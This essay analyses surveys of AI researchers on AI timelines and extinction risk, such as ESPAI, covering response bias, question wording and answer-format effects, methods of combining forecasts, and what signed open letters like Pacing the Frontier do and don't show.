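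Giving respondents different versions of a question has also confused some readers. AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three versions of its question about extinction, and 95% or more of all respondents answered some version. Only about a quarter answered the version about extinction within 100 years, and some critics wrongly concluded that the rest had skipped the question. Everyone also got a separate question on how good or bad the long-run effects of HLMI would be, in which the worst option was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

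Short forms don't guarantee careful answers either. Respondents gave 17,793 answers to the timing questions. In 555 of these, the probability that a milestone had been reached fell over time, which is impossible, and another 568 were incomplete. Grace and colleagues excluded these, along with a couple of hundred others. They could only catch misunderstandings that produced an impossible answer, so a respondent who misread the definition of HLMI but gave a plausible date would have stayed in.

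### Who replied

Self-selection can change a survey's results substantially. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard event on the subject a lightly edited version of ESPAI's extinction question. The median answer was about 50%, ten times ESPAI's. The paper lists other possible reasons for the difference, such as the two years between the surveys and a change to the answer format, but people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are not a random sample.

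To see whether something milder had happened in ESPAI, Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, then looked up each person's gender, region, citations, PhD start year and type of employer in public sources. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. For women the figure was 66%. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the base rate, and people from Asia at 84%. (The journal paper describes this last group as people in Asia, and the *FAQ* as people who took their undergraduate degrees there.)

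The shortage of people from industry probably made little difference, since respondents in industry and academia both gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good and bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the people invited. Respondents with Asian degrees, however, expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others and gave a median of 10% for extinction or similar, compared with 5% for Europeans and North Americans. About 39% of those who answered the HLMI question had Asian degrees, and the true share might be 46%. A more representative sample would therefore show slightly more alarm, and its HLMI forecast would be less than a year earlier.

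Mitchell ignored her invitation, as she does most requests for extra work from strangers. She suspects that people who get less email reply more, which would make the respondents too junior. The citation figures support this, but the effect on the results is unclear. Of respondents with over 1,000 citations, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, almost the same as the 58% among all respondents. The share was 48% among those with at least 20 years in their field, so the median for this group was below 5%. Grace and colleagues describe the effect of seniority as small, which seems fair, but this is the only group in their breakdown that would have produced a different headline.

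AI Impacts relies most on checking how much respondents had thought about the subject. Only 10.3% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, an option described as "a particular interest of mine". AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety. Respondents who could not remember thinking about the subject, or had discussed it a few times at most, gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar, the same as respondents overall. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm, so the overall median doesn't depend on those who did.

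Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%, so having too many of them would raise the average. It is hard to tell by how much, because two tables in the journal paper's appendix conflict. In one, 71% of this group gave an extremely bad outcome a chance above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. In the next, the median answer to the same question is 5% for both groups. Unless the two tables divide people differently, one of them is wrong. The appendix also lists 1,113 people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal", which is 40% of all respondents and makes the sample look considerably more engaged with the subject than the 10.3% figure does.

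### The critics and Grace's replies

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He told Scientific American that many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part and regretted it. He objects that the survey's questions about extinction don't specify how it would happen or what the AI could do.

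These complaints are about precision as well as bias. Dietterich's complaint applies to the question on the long-run effects of HLMI, where the 5% is conditional on HLMI existing. It doesn't apply to the three questions that ask directly about extinction, which refer only to "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems" and had median answers of 5% or 10%. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer because none of those three questions describes a mechanism, so a respondent who can't think of one has to guess what the researchers had in mind. Two of them do narrow the event, one to humans losing control of AI and the other to the next 100 years.

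Critics also point to the survey's funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 survey, and AI Impacts has had support from several funders linked to effective altruism. Grace replies that such work is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money went to respondents to make the sample less biased, and it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on that and then bias the survey for a funder. This answers the charge of deliberate bias, but a team's interests can also shape which questions it thinks of asking. On that point, Grace thinks it is important to know whether most AI researchers take the danger seriously, and that at least one survey should ask.

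She argues that people can't decline to take part because of a topic they don't know is coming. Respondents can see at most three pages before they have to answer a question, and only the third mentions extinction. Half of respondents were asked about everyday harms such as misinformation before any mention of extinction. If the subject annoyed people, many would leave on reaching it, but hardly any did. AI Impacts calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if the 5% who dropped out and the 5% who skipped a question were all the least worried people.

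This is convincing about people who started the survey, but Dietterich never started it. A vague invitation could not have hidden the subject from him, since he complained that the questions were like those "in previous years". Grace and colleagues acknowledge that past editions got a lot of public attention, so more invited researchers probably recognise the survey each time.

### The people who never opened the form

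Looking separately at respondents who had thought little about AI risk addresses the worry that enthusiasts are overrepresented, but it can't show who is missing from the sample. A researcher who has thought about the subject for years and finds it ridiculous is not in that subgroup, and may not be in the sample either.

In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. For the median of all 18,459 researchers to reach 5%, about 49% of the non-respondents would also have to give at least 5%. Suppose that some non-respondents stayed away because they think the danger is nonsense and would all have answered below 5%, while the rest would have answered like the respondents. The median would then stay at 5% as long as these sceptics made up less than about 16% of non-respondents.

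In 2024 AI Impacts added a link where people who declined to take part could say why. Out of tens of thousands, twelve used it. Two gave reasons related to their opinions. One said such research helps the campaign to slow AI down, and the other said long-term risks take attention from present ones. Grace guesses that such motives might explain about 10% of refusals, and considers even that unlikely. Twelve answers are too few to distinguish 10% from two in twelve. The median would not change at 10%, and at two in twelve it would fall just below 5% but would probably still be a few percent.

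Even if every non-respondent had answered zero, about 1,600 published AI researchers would still have put the chance of something like extinction at 5% or more. That is enough to contradict some people's claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

To get some of the missing answers, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of their four groups and pressed them by personal email. Three replied, and all three expected HLMI earlier than the mean of their groups, though one expected it later than the median. Müller and Bostrom concluded that this did not support the idea that non-respondents expect HLMI later, but said that three replies were far too few to be confident.

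Their main results show more clearly how uneven response rates can change an average. The average estimated chance of an "existential catastrophe" was 24% among people who had attended the conferences on general AI, where 65% replied, and 6% among members of the Greek AI association, where 10% replied. The average over all 170 answers was 18%. Weighting each group by the number of people invited rather than the number who replied lowers this to about 12%. So about a third of the published figure came from differences in response rates between groups, before counting any differences between respondents and non-respondents within a group.

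A better test would be to pay a random group of invited researchers much more than $50 and see whether the extra respondents answer differently. AI Impacts says it could still do this. Another rough check is to compare ESPAI with a similar survey by other people. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and others surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors, whose median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in ESPAI in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The gap might come from who ran the survey, who replied, or the year, and it suggests that the 5% could easily be off by a few points.

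### Other surveys of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues defend their 15% response rate by citing M. B. Hamilton's 2003 analysis of online surveys. The median response rate across 199 surveys was 26%, but surveys with longer invitation lists had lower rates, and the analysis predicted about 10% for a list of over 20,000 people. Recent surveys of AI researchers are a better guide, because Hamilton's data are old and come mostly from surveys done outside research.

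| Survey | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Stayed to a late stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and others, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% | not given |
| ESPAI, 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 73% finished |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 95% finished |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* | about 9,400 | 582 | 6% | 86% finished |
| Field | 1,090 | 111 | 10% | 78% reached the final third |
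| O'Brien and colleagues | 515 | 53 | 10% | not given |

ESPAI does well by these standards, and better still compared with the 4% response rate of a recent survey by University College London researchers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) is the closest comparison, because its May 2024 survey used the same six venues and the same year of publications as ESPAI. Its invitation was also neutral and mentioned only AI in general. Only 6% responded, so a vague invitation is not enough by itself to get a high response rate. ESPAI's payments and reminders may explain the difference, or people on the list may have been tired of surveys after getting one seven months earlier.

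In 2023, 95% of ESPAI respondents finished the survey, but in 2022 only 73% finished a very similar form. AI Impacts' argument that dropouts can't have biased the answers therefore holds for 2023 but is much weaker for 2022.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors. He added about 100 PhD students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and participants in an AI safety fellowship. He warns that the 10% response rate is only an estimate. The survey asked people to rate their agreement with nine statements, then read a short passage about AI and rate the statements again. Of the 111 who answered, 24 had dropped out by the final third. ESPAI lost far fewer in about the same time, so people may have left because they had to read a passage and answer the same questions twice, though ESPAI also paid its respondents.

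Field's results help show how much a small group of committed people can distort an average. Respondents rated their agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated" on a five-point scale. Safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and excluding them would raise the overall average only from 3.13 to 3.29. This supports Grace's argument that the safety community is too small to drive ESPAI's results. But across the whole sample, people who were more familiar with terms from the safety literature were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated. Safety researchers, who knew that literature best and worried most, probably account for part of this link. If the link also holds among other respondents, a survey that attracts people familiar with the subject could lean towards concern even with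 few safety researchers.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked precise questions about which kinds of technical research on AI reliability and security deserve funding. An area counted as important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of harm above 100 deaths or $10 billion, and as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. But the survey listed 105 areas, and only 53 of the 515 people invited rated any, fewer than the researchers had hoped.

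In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, respondents chose the fields they knew and rated about five areas each on average, so each question went to someone who understood it. This matters for areas as specialised as confidential computing. It also let people favour their own subject, and because the survey was anonymous, the researchers couldn't check whether they did. Popular areas got up to 16 ratings. The researchers dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three, and invited 45 more experts to fill the gaps. The top-ranked area got a perfect 5 for importance, based on ratings from three people.

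Random assignment would not have given the survey enough data, since even an equal spread would have left between two and three ratings per area. If each person rated five areas, it would take about 5,000 respondents to get as many answers per area as ESPAI gets per task, and ESPAI has never had that many respondents. O'Brien and colleagues could have asked about the 20 broad categories instead, but the questions would have been vaguer. They suggest that they might pay participants next time.

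*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that, in the most recent survey to make the news, more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. In ESPAI in 2023, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. Researchers may well have become more worried in those three years, but the results are hard to compare because ESPAI didn't offer the option of stopping. A different mix of respondents could also produce a rise of that size even if nobody changed their mind.

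## How wording and answer format change what AI experts say

ESPAI assigns questions at random, so it also works as an experiment. If two random groups get different versions of a question and their answers differ by far more than chance would allow, the wording or answer format must have caused the difference, because both groups come from the same 2,778 respondents. Psychologists call this a framing effect when the detail that changed should not matter. Some framing effects on the dates given in ESPAI are much larger than the 11-year gap between respondents with Asian degrees and everyone else.

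### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts asks about two milestones at which machines outdo people at everything. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply" than people. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, somebody could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. For both milestones, AI Impacts tells respondents to think about feasibility and to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

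In 2023 the combined forecast of the 1,714 people who answered about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reached a 50% chance in 2047, while that of the 774 who answered about full automation of labor (FAOL) reached 50% in 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, which was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

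The two sets of questions also differ in their instructions and in the questions that came before them. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Someone who expects a world war might therefore give a later date for FAOL, but this seems unlikely to add 69 years for the group as a whole. Before reaching FAOL, the other group estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for it. They therefore already had in mind a job they thought would be hard to automate, most often one in computing, mathematics or science. The HLMI group had no such prompt and may have been thinking of more ordinary tasks. These earlier questions seem the more likely explanation for the gap, and AI Impacts could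 test this by giving them to half of the HLMI group.

Grace and colleagues also estimated the arrival of human-level AI indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, and projected that pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for high-level machine intelligence than to the 93 for full automation of labor. This only weakly supports the earlier date, since nobody knows how many areas would have to reach human level before machines could do everything.

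### Asking for years or for probabilities

Half of ESPAI's respondents gave years for three set probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for three set dates. Neither format is vaguer than the other. Tom Adamczewski, who wrote new code for analysing the survey, shows the raw answers in a report for AI Impacts. The table gives the median answers about HLMI from Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

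| People who gave years | People who gave probabilities |
|---|---|
| 10% chance within 5 years | 10% chance within 10 years |
| 50% chance within 20 years | 30% chance within 20 years |
| 90% chance within 50 years | 50% chance within 40 years |

When Grace and colleagues combined the answers in each half of the sample, the 50% point was 17 years away (2040) for people who gave years and 34 years away (2057) for people who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 blends the two. People who gave years also gave earlier dates in 2016 and 2022.

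Answer format also affects forecasts for narrower milestones. Of the people who gave years for the automation of retail salespeople, about 85% expected an even chance by 2043 or sooner. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance for 2043 was 50%, so about half of them put the chance at 50% or lower.

One possible explanation is that people asked for an "even chance" name the year they think most likely, while people asked about a particular date look for reasons the milestone might not have been reached by then. The dates offered may also matter. The last one was 40 years away for HLMI and 50 years away for the other milestones. This difference began as a mistake in an earlier edition, and the researchers kept it so that the results would stay comparable.

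### Turning three answers into one date

No respondent gives a complete forecast, so the researchers have to build one from three answers. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's answers, showing how the probability rises over time. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, and choose the curve that minimizes

(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²

where each p is a probability from the respondent and each q is the curve's probability at the same date. Then, for every year, they take the mean of all the curves. The headline date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

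A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points. Adamczewski estimates that the fit is extremely poor for more than 15% of the answers. One person gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with his own curves that pass through all three points, the combined dates barely changed. The poor fits are a flaw, but they don't explain any of the large gaps.

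The method used to combine the curves matters much more. Averaging the years doesn't work, because Grace and colleagues recorded the answer "never" as 100 million years. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Eight "never" answers in every thousand would be enough to produce a mean that high.

Averaging the probabilities avoids this, but the mean can still mislead when opinion is split. For FAOL, many respondents had curves close to 0% in 2100 and many others had curves close to 100%, so the mean for that year mostly reflects the relative size of the two groups. It would be wrong to read the 2116 date as showing that a typical researcher puts the odds at 50%.

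Adamczewski takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean. In the early years the median is lower than the mean, because a few people who give high probabilities pull the mean up. In later years the median is higher, because people who think the event will take centuries pull the mean down. He also merges the answers on HLMI and FAOL, giving each question equal weight. The table compares his result with his rerun of the published method, which puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110 rather than the published 2116.

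| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, published method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

He merges the two because readers otherwise choose the one they like. He looked at 20 articles that cite the survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The sample is small, but it fits how people usually talk about the survey.

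Merging the two wordings stops people from picking a favourite, but it also hides the experiment's most important finding. Nobody was asked the merged question, and the date of 2073 depends on weighting the two wordings equally. Adamczewski has moderate confidence that merging is an improvement and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. He is much surer that the results should show how far respondents disagree. On his merged curve, the middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% by 2048. Part of that spread comes from the wording, so he allows in a footnote that purists might call expert opinion on the question "undefined or unstable".

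### Three questions about extinction

The questions about extinction held up better. AI Impacts asked one group how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A second version added "within the next 100 years". A third gave the cause as human inability to control future advanced AI systems.

Both additions narrow the event, so neither should raise the probability. As expected, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% was lower with the time limit (41%) than without it (47%), and the median was 5% in both groups. But when the loss of control was added, the share rose to 51% and the median to 10%. This may be an example of the conjunction fallacy, since people often judge a more detailed story to be more likely than a general one that includes it.

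The doubled median makes the effect look bigger than it is. Many people answer with round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median can jump between them when a few answers change. The four-point gap between groups of 1,321 and 661 people could also be due to chance, though the medians were 5% and 10% in 2022 too.

The three versions also share a less noticeable problem, a vague phrase. AI Impacts acknowledges that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction rather than other forms of permanent disempowerment. Some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments, which suggests that the share for literal extinction may be low. A headline reporting that researchers see a 5% chance of extinction is therefore more precise than the question was.

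Some changes in wording make almost no difference. In 2023, half of the people asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research saw an extra example about measuring and reducing bias in AI models. Their answers were practically the same as the other half's.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

A far larger effect comes from a survey of the public. Alongside its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting exercise for experts and superforecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5%. In a follow-up with the same sample, the institute first gave examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the probability in the form "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than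 5%.

The follow-up changed both the examples and the answer format, so it can't show which of them lowered the answers. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader blamed the format, because people usually see percentages used for ordinary events and odds used for lotteries. Another suspected the examples and suggested a test that would show some people rare events written as percentages and others common events written as odds.

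An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought that the tournament's own participants were probably less affected, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but another reader replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If the effect on experts were a thousand times weaker than on the public, it would still cut their estimates by a factor of 750.

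Katja Grace doubts that the result carries over to ESPAI, for several reasons. Someone who believes in a chance of 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those were all attempts to express a tiny number. As far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once, and even if it is common, the "1 in X" answers may not be the more reliable ones. People who think more about AI risk should also come across other rare events and lower their estimates, but ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than those who had not.

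The first two reasons are weaker than they seem. The college graduates also had a median of 5%, and then gave 1 in 15 million, so people can evidently move from one to the other. The last reason is better, but Grace and colleagues themselves point out that people may think a lot about AI risk because they are already worried. Her point about which answer to trust seems the strongest. Being reminded of lightning strikes could correct a careless 5% or push people towards numbers that suit lightning strikes. AI Impacts could easily test whether the "1 in X" version changes researchers' answers by giving it to a random part of its next sample.

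The uncertainty about small numbers also affects averages. In Adamczewski's example, one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, so their mean is 5.5%. If the second says 0.1% instead, the mean falls only to 5.05%, even though that estimate is ten times lower. Taking the geometric mean of the odds (the square root of their product) gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. This method reflects very low estimates better if they are sincere, but it distorts the average more if they come from the answer format. Adamczewski couldn't apply it to the ESPAI dates because too many of the probabilities were 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the result zero.

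### Naming one worry

So far the comparisons have been between people who gave numbers. A research team at University College London (UCL) left numbers out. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report a survey from the summer of 2024 that included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team invited about 99,500 authors of AI papers posted to an online repository, without payment, and analysed the answers of 4,260. (They give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. The figure of 4% that AI Impacts uses counts only the people whose answers the team kept.)

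Of the 3,718 people who answered the open question, only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. O'Donovan and colleagues present the result as a correction to the focus on speculative, long-term risks. They also criticise ESPAI for treating researchers as forecasters and for excluding other ways of thinking about risk.

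UCL's 3% is a share of people, while ESPAI's 5% is the median probability that respondents gave. If every researcher thought there was a 5% chance of extinction and a 90% chance that AI would flood the internet with false information, the median probability of extinction would be 5%, but nobody would name extinction as the most likely harm. The dispute over LEAP's scenario question is also about confusing these two kinds of figure.

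The same effect appears within ESPAI. Besides its questions about probability, it asked 1,345 people how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly chosen goals was not in the top five. The same survey therefore produced both the 5% median and a list of worries much like UCL's.

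The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers, giving each one up to three of 51 labels. Separate labels covered "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). One "disempowerment" answer mentioned the "eventual disempowerment of humans", which sounds very close to what ESPAI's extinction questions cover. The four labels add up to at most 10.4%, roughly level with malicious use. Karanam, the main coder, notes in a short article on the results, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Karanam still concludes that such fears are a small part of the picture. That seems right, since even 10% would leave nine in ten researchers most worried about something else.

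The UCL survey also shows a format effect. When respondents ticked possible harms on a list, the three they chose most often were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. In the open question, privacy got 4.0% and training data 1.1%. Researchers evidently agree that using people's data without consent is harmful when they see it on a list, but few think of it first. Lists remind people of concerns and sometimes suggest them. Suggestion is also the core of Thomas Dietterich's complaint in Scientific American that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. An open question avoids this but records only each person's top worry.

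The UCL result gives some reason to doubt that respondents mean 5% literally. Someone who multiplied the size of each harm by its probability would probably name extinction even at 1%. Either researchers' worries depend more on how near and likely a harm is than on how large, or many of them don't hold the number very firmly. The survey had no question about probability, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

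### Exact questions and unsettled opinions

ESPAI's HLMI question comes fairly close to passing the clairvoyant test, and a clairvoyant would give matching answers whether asked for years or for probabilities. The respondents' answers differed between the two formats. Only 7.6% of them said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI might arrive, so most were probably working out an answer on the spot, based partly on the format. A more exact definition would not have fixed this, because it can make everyone think about the same event but can't give them a settled opinion about it. A larger sample wouldn't have helped either, since both halves already had more than 800 people. The gap is visible only because the survey used both formats, and a survey that used one would produce a single date with no sign that the format had affected it.

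Repeating the same wording makes it easier to see whether opinion has changed, because any distortion from the wording should be about the same each time. Even so, between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved more than 25 years later. Fewer than 100 people answered the FAOL question in 2016, so some of that difference is probably noise.

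The change from 2022 to 2023 is more convincing. The forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, the forecast for FAOL moved 48 years earlier, and the forecasts for all four single occupations also moved earlier. Even the more cautious format in 2023 gave a forecast of 34 years, compared with 37 years from both formats combined in 2022. Researchers had come to expect human-level machines sooner, but the size of the shift, 13 or 48 years, depends on which question they were asked.

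## One-sentence statements and polls of a few questions

Even one ESPAI question takes some work, because respondents have to read a definition and come up with a number. To sign a public statement, people only have to read a sentence or two and add their names. Statements have therefore attracted people who rarely fill in questionnaires, including the heads of the leading AI companies.

### Why prominent people sign

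In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a 22-word sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. The news report *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’* explains that the text was kept short to avoid disagreement among the signatories.

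Each claim added to a statement gives some people a reason not to sign. Suppose every claim puts off one in five of the people who would otherwise sign. A text with one claim keeps 80% of them, and a text with five keeps 0.8⁵, or 33%. Organisers who want famous names therefore leave out probabilities, dates and detailed policies. An exact statement takes hardly any more time to sign than a vague one, unlike an exact question, but it loses people who disagree with the details.

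In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more demanding text, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything, until two conditions hold. Fortune (2025) reported that one is a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and the other is strong public support. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, Prince Harry and Richard Branson. Altman and Hassabis, whose companies were trying to build such systems, did not sign. Nobody specified how broad the consensus has to be. To find out whether it exists, somebody would have to survey experts and make the usual choices about wording and whom to invite.

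*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, came out on 28 July and regained the executives' signatures by asking for less. It warns of "a real risk" that AI will develop faster than people can understand or control it, and that society "may need the option to buy time". The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. They don't have to slow down themselves or say when anyone should. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

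### Who is missing from the list

The number of signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* depends on the date of the count. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gave the first-day total. The statement's own page later showed 1,171, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August. None of these is a response rate, because nobody knows how many employees saw the statement and chose not to sign.

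Even the number of people who could have signed is unclear. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* and counted 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Google employs well over 100,000 people, so 191 is a tiny share of its staff, but it would be a much larger share of those who build frontier models. The list also includes a recruiter, a content producer and an account executive. They fit the statement's description of its signers as employees of frontier AI companies, but the total overstates the number of AI researchers who signed.

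Anthropic's 47% share of the list might mean that its staff worry more than other companies' staff, that people sign more readily when their chief executive has signed, or that more Anthropic staff got the link from a colleague. The organisers let people sign without showing their names, which should help anyone who fears an employer's reaction, and 267 of the first 1,134 signatories did so.

People who agree with a statement can also be missing from its list of signatories. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the existential risk from AI. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explains that they wanted to answer the suspicion that such warnings are hype from AI companies. Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, is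 a Fellow and supports the letter, but he could not sign it because he has worked with the AI industry. *Pacing the Frontier*, by contrast, was open only to people with jobs in the industry. Comparing the two lists therefore can't show whether insiders or outsiders worry more.

Other people don't sign a statement because they agree with only part of it. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". It had over 7,000 signatures a week later, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). One of the responses is by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but expects the idea of what counts as understanding to change, as it has before.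 A survey could have recorded that he agrees with the declaration's premise and rejects its conclusion.

The full list of Fields medallists is public, and about fifty are alive, so roughly half of the living medallists launched the declaration. That is much more informative than 7,000 signatures from a profession of unknown size, but it doesn't show what the other half think. Some may not have been invited, and others may dislike signing things. The medallist Timothy Gowers explained his decision in a blog post, *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), but few people who decline will do that.

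Signature counts can't be added together or compared directly. CMS (2026), a law firm, reported that over 200 economists, AI researchers and executives had signed "We Must Act Now", a warning about the economic effects of AI, on 13 July. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed both that statement and *Pacing the Frontier*, so adding the totals would count him twice. Willison describes a third letter from the same month, in which 235 companies argued for openly available models, partly to head off government limits on them. Anthropic didn't sign, but said three days later that it had never wanted a ban. A company's signature doesn't show how many of its employees agree, so comparing 235 companies with 1,324 employees doesn't show which view has more support.

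### What a signature means

People can sign the same statement for very different reasons, as some signers' comments on *Pacing the Frontier* show. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate, and would like them to start designing ways to do so before the government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race down. An Anthropic employee from outside the United States considers American support vital to the "liberties of the free world". Only 76 of the 1,171 signers commented, so the reasons of the rest are unknown.

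The signatures also don't show how worried each signer is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% could sensibly sign the 22-word sentence, but so could someone who puts it at 0.1%, since nuclear war is a global priority even at low odds. The answers to the UCL survey's open question didn't show how worried respondents were either.

Other people then fill in what the signers left out. The headline of *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the signers as asking for help with "an AI slowdown plan", although the article's first sentence correctly adds that the tools are for use if a slowdown becomes necessary. A week after publication, the US congressman Josh Gottheimer went further. A press release from his office, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), cites the letter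 in support of "clear, mandatory rules", which the signers had not asked for.

Statements are good evidence against sweeping claims, though. Since July 2026, the signatures of people who run research at the largest companies have refuted the claim that only outsiders and safety researchers want the option of slowing AI down, however many of the signers' colleagues disagree. The signatures are also public, so the signers can expect questions about them, unlike people who answer an anonymous survey.

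### Polls with an option to disagree

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risk from AI. He published the answers as *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*. He asked for the chance that the overall value of the future "will be drastically less than it could have been" because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the chance that this would happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people (38%) replied, and their median answers were 20% and 30%, respectively.

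Bensinger surveyed a known list of 117 people, and 44 replied. At least half of the 44 answered 30% or more to the question about AI systems. Even if everyone who didn't reply would have said zero, about 22 of the 117, or 19%, put the chance that high, so the view was common in this group. The result is weak evidence about AI researchers in general, since people tend to choose work on AI risk because they already think the risk is large.

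The size of the number is harder to interpret. A clairvoyant would have to ask how much worse counts as "drastically" and which future is the standard of comparison. A respondent who expects people to survive but achieve a tenth of what they might have could give a high answer without expecting anyone to die. Comparing Bensinger's 30% with ESPAI's 5% therefore doesn't show that safety researchers think extinction is six times as likely.

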